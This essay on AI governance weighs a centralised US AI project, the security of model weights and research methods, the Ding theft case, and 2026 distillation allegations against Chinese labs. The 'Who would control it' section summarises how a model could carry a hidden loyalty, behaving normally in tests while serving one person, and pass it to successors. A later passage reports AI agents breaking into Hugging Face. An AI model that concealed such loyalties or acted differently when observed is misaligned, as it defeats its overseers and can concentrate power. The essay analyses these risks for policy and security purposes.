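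Forethought expects China to speed up in response, though it concedes that China may not have enough chips to keep up. China might also try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Stalin's response to Hiroshima is a loose parallel. He set up a special committee to build a bomb two weeks after the attack, but he was reacting to a weapon that had just destroyed a city, so his response is little guide to how Beijing would react to a merger of companies.

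Aschenbrenner would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own projects to build it. Beijing would have to believe that promise while the US gained power over China through a project justified partly by the need to beat it. That justification would also make it harder for the US government to defend a pause at home.

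Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high under an American national project and medium under light regulation like today's. They also rate the national project as worse for the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime, equally bad for loss of control of AI, and better only for misuse by criminals and other rogue actors. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an internationally agreed halt.

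A rival would probably care more about the aim of dominance than about how many companies pursued it. But Washington would find it harder to deny that aim if it had put the whole industry under national-security direction.

### Who would control it

Aschenbrenner argues that a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. The American armed forces could already overthrow it, but courts, elections and officers' refusal to obey illegal orders have restrained the government's power for centuries. OpenAI's special governance structure was a much weaker restraint when its board tried to remove Sam Altman.

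However, Aschenbrenner observes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would do most of their work. The same is true of a president or a project director. Officers can block an illegal order only if the leader needs them to carry it out. If AI systems ran the drones, the cyber operations and much of the administration, a leader wouldn't need the officers who refused.

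*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of three ways AI could help a few people seize power: leaders could replace officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could hide such a loyalty inside a model, and a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. Someone who controlled training could hide a loyalty by teaching the model to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it mattered. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Independent experts might discover the hidden loyalty, but merging AI projects into one would leave fewer experts outside it.

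A merger could also reduce everyone else's access to the best models. Companies have to sell access to good models because their competitors do, but a state project could keep its best models to itself and still be funded. Forethought adds that the government would be more closely involved with one project than with several, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a separate company can act as a check on the government. Because Anthropic could refuse and sue, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted and judges reviewed how it had treated the company. Officials running a state project might have settled the matter in private. But this check was limited because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI instead.

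A project's founders could write some protections into its rules, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project became very powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the scope of her proposals, but she does want a plan for responding to an attempted power grab by insiders, possibly with emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That plan would be little use if the president were behind the attempt.

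Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power. It puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks such a disaster is much more likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for more safety, but would first need good evidence that a single project would be safer.

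### Public ownership for democratic reasons

Some supporters of public ownership want AI to serve the public better, whether or not it helps the United States beat China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. The models would carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data, and Congress would oversee the work.

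Anthropic's stock market listing shows that investors have not abandoned it, but the company was losing money at the time, so Schneier and Sanders's proposal may yet become relevant. They would also cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let unhappy researchers leave. That could work after a crash that left few better-paid jobs elsewhere, but it would be a serious problem while rival companies were still hiring.

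*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes a less drastic option than a single state-led project. The government would build and run its own computing and models alongside the private ones, and regulate AI companies somewhat like utilities. The paper argues that a state that relies on contractors is exposed to the opinions of the contractors' owners, and cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. It also argues that government experts could judge suppliers' offers better, and that an in-house alternative would give suppliers a reason to lower their prices.

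Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, finds much of this unrealistic. Lockwood (2024) argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the government can't hire leading AI researchers cheaply and that building a second frontier industry would cost too much. He adds that national laboratories already run excellent supercomputers with contractors' help. He also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product from the government over a political difference. The Anthropic dispute has since made Sitaraman and Pascal's worry look more reasonable, although Anthropic refused only particular uses. Lockwood's cost objection still seems strong for frontier models, but it is weaker for a modest public model built on open weights, which could handle routine government work.

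These democratic arguments call for a different kind of project from Aschenbrenner's. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models and regard the pursuit of AGI as antisocial, while Aschenbrenner wants a secret project to reach superintelligence first. A state-owned laboratory would have to choose between openness and secrecy, because publishing its work would help the rivals it was supposed to beat, and secrecy would prevent much of the public scrutiny that justified state ownership.

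### Designs in between

A government could centralise only part of the work, or share control with allies. Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies resembles the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Countries that paid more into that programme got more technology and earlier access, but it is notorious for running late and over budget. Belfield ranks his partnership ahead of both private and purely national projects for safety, avoiding provocation and preventing misuse. He ranks it below a national project for security, because it would involve more countries, and last for feasibility.

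Belfield expects allies to restrain Washington because they could object or withdraw. He also expects the United States to make the final decisions and the data centres to be in the United States under American guard. The allies' control over chip supplies would give them the most leverage while the project was still buying chips. Once the data centres were full, an ally that left would lose its access but might do the project very little harm. Allies would therefore need to secure their rights at the start, perhaps including a formal vote on large training runs.

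Forethought suggests two other compromises. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The table sets these designs beside a full merger:

| Design | Theft | Pressure to rush | Foreign reaction | Concentration of power |
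|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | One very valuable target, with state protection | Little from domestic rivals, much from foreign ones | Probably the strongest | Greatest |
| Allied partnership | As above, with more countries to vet | Lower if the allies have a clear lead | Probably milder | Shared, if allies keep real leverage |
| Central first-stage training, private adaptation | The central models, plus the copies that companies receive | Companies compete over products more than over new models | Depends on who runs the centre | High at the centre, with wider access |
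| Separate companies, central approval | Several targets, which the state can help protect | Limited by the approving body | Probably the mildest | Lowest, though a few companies remain powerful |

Central approval looks like the best of these options if the state can protect several companies at once. It would slow the most dangerous training runs while keeping competing companies that could expose a hidden loyalty or refuse an improper demand. The approving body would still need protection from a president who wanted to move quickly, and from companies that wanted it to hold back their rivals.

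## Stealing model weights and research methods

A country that leaves its frontier developers as separate companies gives foreign spies several targets. Spies can try to steal a model's weights, which are one large file, or the methods behind the model, known as algorithmic insights. These exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and a researcher can pass some of them on in a single conversation.

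### What a thief gets

A thief who has a model's weights can use the model almost at once. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names only two other things the thief needs, which are chips to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the stolen file. A single theft captures the result of all the developer's spending on chips, data and experiments, but it doesn't show the thief how to make the next model.

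A thief who steals methods can use them to improve models, but doesn't get a model to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every later model more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and good engineers. A thief without those could sell the method to someone who had them.

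A rough calculation shows what methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

times as much compute for the same result. By stealing the latest methods, it could save nearly two-thirds of its training compute.

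Stealing research methods wouldn't make up for a large shortage of chips. The United States has about five times China's computing capacity. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, a developer would need methods almost 19 months ahead of its rival's to offset that gap (8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6). Theft can only give it the same methods as its rival, because the victim still has them. The eight-month figure is also an average from an earlier period, and some methods may help less on smaller training runs.

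A valuable method can be easy to steal. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, is short enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise. Rivals can pick up some ideas without stealing anything, by watching what a new product does.

### RAND's five security levels

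For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, and sorted them into nine categories. In the first four, thieves can exploit software flaws, use stolen passwords, defeat the system that controls who can open a file, or get round that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy. The other five are attacks aimed at AI software in particular, spies and pressure on staff, surveillance and interception, physical break-ins, and compromised suppliers.

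RAND also ranked attackers by their people, time and money, and matched each rank with a security level from SL1 to SL5. The 2026 study uses the same ranks for the theft of research methods. Its measures are additions to those that protect weights, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What that attacker has | Examples of what the level adds for methods |
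|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted disks; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or a job at the company | Formal compartments, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour, no personal devices |
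| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Offline networks, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | Complete isolation, government-cleared staff, no remote work |

RAND words its definition of SL5 more cautiously than the others. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks it is meant for, but RAND says only that someone "could plausibly" claim a system at SL5 would do so. Nobody can easily test a defence against a thousand experts who have years to prepare. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations every year, so a company at SL3 depends on not being the target of one.

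### Guarding what people know

The 2026 study, which draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Five of the new ones are former employees, skilled questioning, surveillance inside a building, surveillance outside a building, and glancing at someone's screen. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who gave something away by accident at a conference or a party. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

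Weights are simpler to protect than research methods because almost nobody needs to read them. From SL2 upwards, a company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, which removes many of the ways to steal them. It can't do the same with methods, because researchers have to discuss them, write them down and use them in code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing staff into compartments, groups that each know about only one area of research. At SL2 this is a habit of telling only the people who need to know. At SL3 the company keeps a list of who belongs to each compartment. SL4 adds encryption and operating-system controls, so that a spy who gets a job at the company should reach only one area. At SL5 nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

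An AI assistant that can search all of a company's code may accidentally reveal one team's work to another, defeating these compartments. The companies most likely to need compartments also have the most AI assistants.

The study's ratings are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed about some of the more expensive measures. Those from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought the rooms were essential against a capable state. Either group could be right. The intelligence specialists have seen attacks that remain secret, but they may also be used to budgets that no company would accept.

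### How long a terabyte takes

The size of the weights helps the defender. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, so the file leaves in

10¹² ÷ (125 × 10⁶) = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

A thief could do that overnight. If the company limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the same file takes

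10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10 million seconds ≈ 116 days.

The limit gives the company almost four months to notice the theft. It also makes the stolen copy less valuable, because open-weight models may have caught up by the time the copying is finished.

Such a limit is harder to apply to a model that serves the public. In the earlier example of ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day each, the service handles about 1.2 million tokens a second, or up to 4.6 megabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. A one-terabyte file would take two and a half days to send at that rate, or about four months if a thief hid it in a fiftieth of the traffic. So a company also has to check what its servers are sending and to whom. Limits work best on machines used for training and research, which have little reason to send anything outside.

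Limits on how fast data can leave a network do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. A copy of the weights held in a less protected place, such as a customer's data centre, is only as secure as that place. A thief who accepts a rougher, compressed copy needs less time to send it out. Distillation avoids the limits because it uses the answers that the company sends to its customers.

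Limits on outgoing data do very little to protect research methods from theft. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, which a thief could send out in one minute at 100 kilobytes per second.

### The Ding case and others

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He took know-how for building the machines that train models, and the charges did not concern model weights.

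While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", in a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make him appear to be at the office.

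In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended his actions to benefit a foreign government or knew that they would. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts because prosecutors had not shown this for the period when Ding copied the files. Ding applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai authorities only in late 2023, after the uploads had ended. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

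The theft convictions stood. Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. The case shows how easily an insider can copy a company's methods, but it is poor evidence that the Chinese state was behind the theft.

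Other insider cases have followed. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files on its Grok models when he was about to join OpenAI. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets about processor security from Google and other companies, and alleged that some of the material went to Iran. The xAI suit is a dispute between companies, and the criminal case isn't specifically about AI.

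Outsiders have taken methods too. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, according to a 2024 New York Times report. The hacker learned details of the company's designs but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public.

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The nearest cases are leaks of two models that their developers had chosen to share with outsiders. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and in early 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its time.

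OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). They got in partly by using login details that were already publicly exposed. OpenAI did not mention stolen weights in its account of the breach.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. A victim may not know about a theft, or may keep it quiet as OpenAI did in 2023, and a spy agency with a stolen model would have good reason to keep it secret.

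### What laboratories promise

In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It designed these and other protections to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target Anthropic or insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. That is roughly SL3, with an important gap in protection against insiders.

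Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. xAI promised that year to keep its most important model information safe from a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out the attackers at SL4 and SL5. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved sensitive work to offline computers and allowed staff to discuss some projects only with colleagues cleared for them. No company claimed SL5 in these commitments, and companies often revise such policies.

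Outside assessments are rare and informal, and no public audit appears to place any of these companies at a particular security level. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025, put its fictional leading American company at SL2 in early 2026. That rating was a guess by well-informed outsiders, and SL2 is far below the level needed to stop a state from stealing model weights.

In late July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security company, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of some people who used OpenAI's community forum, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, and the researchers said they could have gone on to internal email. The flaw was in forum software from another company, which is the kind of supplier problem that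 RAND lists. The researchers didn't claim to have come near the model weights, but a thief would look for research methods in employees' conversations and email.

The Hacktron team used Anthropic's Claude. One model found the flaw but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released a stronger model that night, and the team broke in the next day. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three team members, estimated that the work, which took the team less than three days, would have taken him two to three months without AI. RAND defined its attackers by people, time and money. If Pedhapati's estimate is even roughly right, a team with the budget of an SL2 attacker may now be able to do some of what used to require an SL3 attacker. A company that was at SL3 in 2024 and hasn't changed its security since is probably below that level today.

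### What a state stands to gain

Stealing a frontier model's weights appears to be much cheaper than training the model. By the estimate given earlier, a frontier training run in November 2026 might cost $2.5 billion, while an operation by a leading state agency costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale. Even if only one attempt in 50 succeeded, each stolen model would cost up to $500 million, a fifth of the cost of training.

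Stealing a model's weights puts a state only about four months ahead of the open-weight models it could download for free. That lead could be worth $500 million to a cyber agency in a crisis, but very little to a ministry that wants the model to process forms. To hide the theft, the state must also keep its use of the model secret. If it offered the model to its own companies, someone would probably recognise it.

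A state that already has good laboratories may gain more from stealing research methods than from stealing weights. Much of a developer's research computing goes on experiments, and a rival with the records could skip many of those that failed. It could also use the results openly, because proving that an idea was stolen is much harder than recognising a copied model. A small state without laboratories would gain more from weights, as long as it had enough chips to run them.

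The punishments for governments have been mild so far. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the United States first used a 2023 law against trade-secret theft in February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian dealer in stolen software and two companies. On 19 October the United States applied the law to Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups. American officials say MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its early funding. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

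Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in any of the five sanctioned entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). This could hurt MiraclePlus, which has also backed an AI computing company and a robot maker that have no known connection with Ding. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets and promised "necessary measures" in reply.

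None of these penalties fell on a government, and they would probably not deter one that thought a frontier model important to its security. A state found to have stolen a leading model's weights might face a much harsher response, but there is no precedent.

### Whether a company can reach SL5 alone

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some measures at SL4 and SL5 "might not be achievable" without government help, and that isolated buildings and vetted staff could take years to arrange. Their claim about government help is more cautious than the one people often make, that no company could reach SL5 without it.

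Money probably isn't the main obstacle to defending against an SL5 attacker. Such an attacker has up to $1 billion for an operation lasting several years, and Anthropic spent nearly ten times that on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. The defender has to protect everything while the attacker needs only one way in, but a company of that size can afford shielded rooms, offline networks and separate suppliers for each compartment.

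The claim is strongest on vetting. The study calls for staff with government clearance or something equivalent, but a company can't check applicants against secret intelligence files. It also can't lawfully find out which of its employees a foreign agency has approached. Without such warnings, it would know less about the world's best spies than they know about it. So the claim seems right about people and intelligence, but doubtful about engineering.

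Government help also can't remove the conflict between SL5 and selling a product. The most protected work would have to stay on networks with no outside connection. A company could keep an unreleased model there, but serving millions of customers from data centres in several countries puts the weights in many more places, and the state can prevent that only by restricting sales. A realistic aim might be SL5 for the newest research and a lower level for models already on sale.

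### What secrecy costs

At SL4, staff would have to report personal relationships, submit to checks when they left the building, and let the company review what they published. They could work remotely only from approved places. They couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers, though a frontier developer could install its own. At SL5, they would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site.

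Compartments can slow research even when everyone accepts the rules, because good ideas often come from combining two areas. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists from different divisions discuss their problems together, although the army wanted them kept strictly separate. These discussions helped the scientists solve the difficult design of the plutonium bomb, but they also helped Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy among them, learn how it worked.

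Requiring security clearances would also make hiring harder. American clearances normally go only to citizens, and many top researchers come from abroad. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, compared with 37% who had earned theirs in the United States. A laboratory that employed only cleared staff would lose many of its best people, some of them to rivals. A company could limit the damage by requiring clearance only for its most sensitive work.

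Slower research also reduces the lead that strict security is meant to protect. Suppose a developer is four months ahead, and security slows its research by a quarter while its rival continues at full speed. The developer loses about a week of its lead every month, and after 16 months the lead is gone. The security is worth having if a theft would probably have ended the lead sooner. With a slowdown of only 5%, the lead would last more than six years.

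## Distillation and open-weight models as routes to capability

A rival can learn from a laboratory's models without breaking into its systems. In distillation, it opens an account, asks a model questions and trains its own model on the answers. It can also download any model whose developer has published the weights. Neither route yields the world's best model, but a developer that uses them well can stay within months of it.

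### How one model learns from another

Researchers at Google developed distillation in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. A large model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each possible label for a photograph. A smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities instead of only the correct label. If the teacher gives "dog" 90%, "wolf" 9% and "car" almost nothing, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

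Companies that sell language models mostly return text without the probabilities, so distillers now collect text. They give the teacher many tasks, keep the good answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and train the student to predict that text token by token, as in ordinary training. The teacher can also mark the student's own attempts. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, described this kind of distillation as simply a way to make training data in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

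### What the student gains

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta with about three billion weights. Copies of the model were trained on worked solutions from three commercial models, then tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
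| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's solutions | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's solutions | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Nearly all the gain on the school problems came from seeing the reasoning. The reasoning helped much less on the harder problems, where scores with Gemini's solutions were less than one point higher than with bare answers.

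The jump from under 1% to over 50% probably makes distillation look more effective than it is. An untuned model often fails such tests because it doesn't answer in the expected form. Meta reported about 78% on GSM8K for its own further-trained version of the same model, although its test conditions may have differed. The student had therefore learned to use only part of the ability that its earlier training made possible.

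A student model that is already good at a task may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the answers of a larger Alibaba model, and the student's score on 500 MATH problems went from 68.4% to 67.8%. Training on answers without the reasoning cut the score to 31.4%. The two models came from the same family, so the student may have had little to learn from the larger one.

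The student's size also limits what it can learn. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion weights stayed well below its teacher however the experimenters changed the training, while one with 4 billion weights overtook it. All these models are tiny by frontier standards, and most of the tests are in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But the results all indicate that distillation works best on a base model that can nearly do the task already.

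That base model is where most of the chips go. In the largest case Anthropic has alleged, Alibaba exchanged 151 million requests and answers with Claude over three months. Suppose each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, which is a guess. Then:

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 302 billion tokens

That is about 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3, so one pass through the answers would take about 2% of the compute. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) puts the price of output from Anthropic's Fable model at $50 per million tokens. Even at that price, the answers would cost only about $15 million. But they are of little use to a company without a good model to train on them. Such a company could start from someone else's open-weight model, though the result would then depend on how good that model was. Training the student model further on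 its own attempts, graded by the teacher model, takes more compute.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects measures against distillation to slow the smaller updates between big releases, and limits on computing power to hurt the large training runs behind flagship models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot is among the companies Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation, so even a heavy user of distillation apparently still needs chips.

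### The accusations of 2026

In a memorandum sent on 12 February to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). In extracts published by The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically.

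Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

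On 23 April, the White House science office also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The accusation came in a memorandum signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The office promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Kratsios conceded that the distilled models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

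The alleged scale then grew. In June, Anthropic wrote to senators accusing Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports new figures that Anthropic published in September. The table compares them with the February figures.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
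|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Alibaba's September total is five times the June figure for an overlapping period, so either the traffic rose very fast or Anthropic found requests it had missed. The counts are a poor measure of how much the companies benefited. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its replies, so some of the traffic may have served purposes besides training.

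On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named StepFun and the five companies in the table. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged the campaigns had run since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

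### The replies, and what outsiders have confirmed

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the September advisory. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. In 2025, responding to an earlier version of the charge, DeepSeek told reviewers for *Nature* that its R1 model hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text.

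In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called the US accusations baseless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It objected to terms of use that shut out whole countries and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials privately told US officials in July that they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments.

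Nobody outside the accusing companies and the American government has publicly verified the fake accounts or the totals. The nearest thing to independent confirmation is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation from American models was widespread and often open. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The documents confirm that Chinese researchers distil American models, but not that Chinese flagship models depend on it.

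There is still disagreement over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that the US government regards it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and pointed to engineering, algorithms and data as well. Toner found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought this was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Her view fits the experiments better, because a student model with a weak base gains far less from distillation than one with a good base. The American agencies may have secret evidence for their stronger claim.

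The coming year could settle part of this. American developers have tightened their defences against distillation, and Z.ai and Moonshot face delays, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas chips arrived at almost the same time, which makes the effect of those defences harder to measure.

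American penalties have so far been mostly threats. In April a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of distillers and let the president freeze their property. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Washington had already considered listing DeepSeek over alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had listed no company over distillation by mid-October.

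### Is it theft?

Breach of contract is the easiest complaint to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so anyone who opened accounts under false names for this purpose broke the terms. Lying about one's identity to obtain a service may also be fraud. But contract claims are private disputes, and an American company would struggle to collect damages from a laboratory in Hangzhou. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

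A trade-secret claim is harder, because the laboratory sells its model's answers to any customer it accepts, and American law allows people to take apart a product they have lawfully bought. A 2020 federal appeals court ruling gives the laboratories a helpful precedent, though. It concerned a business that had obtained millions of insurance quotes copied automatically from a rival's public website. Anyone could look up one quote, but the court held that taking enough of them to rebuild the site's database could still be an improper way to acquire a trade secret. Toner suggests a similar argument for distillation that lets a competitor recreate a laboratory's training data. The argument is strongest for reasoning that the laboratory deliberately hides from customers.

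Copyright gives the laboratories little help. American law doesn't protect machine-written text with no human author, and OpenAI's terms in any case give customers the rights to the answers they receive.

DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids competitors to distil its models. That difference would weaken any claim by Beijing that all this is ordinary imitation, like carmakers dismantling each other's cars or American developers distilling Chinese models. The ministry's objection to the terms themselves is stronger, because a ban on using a product to build a competing one protects the seller as well as national security.

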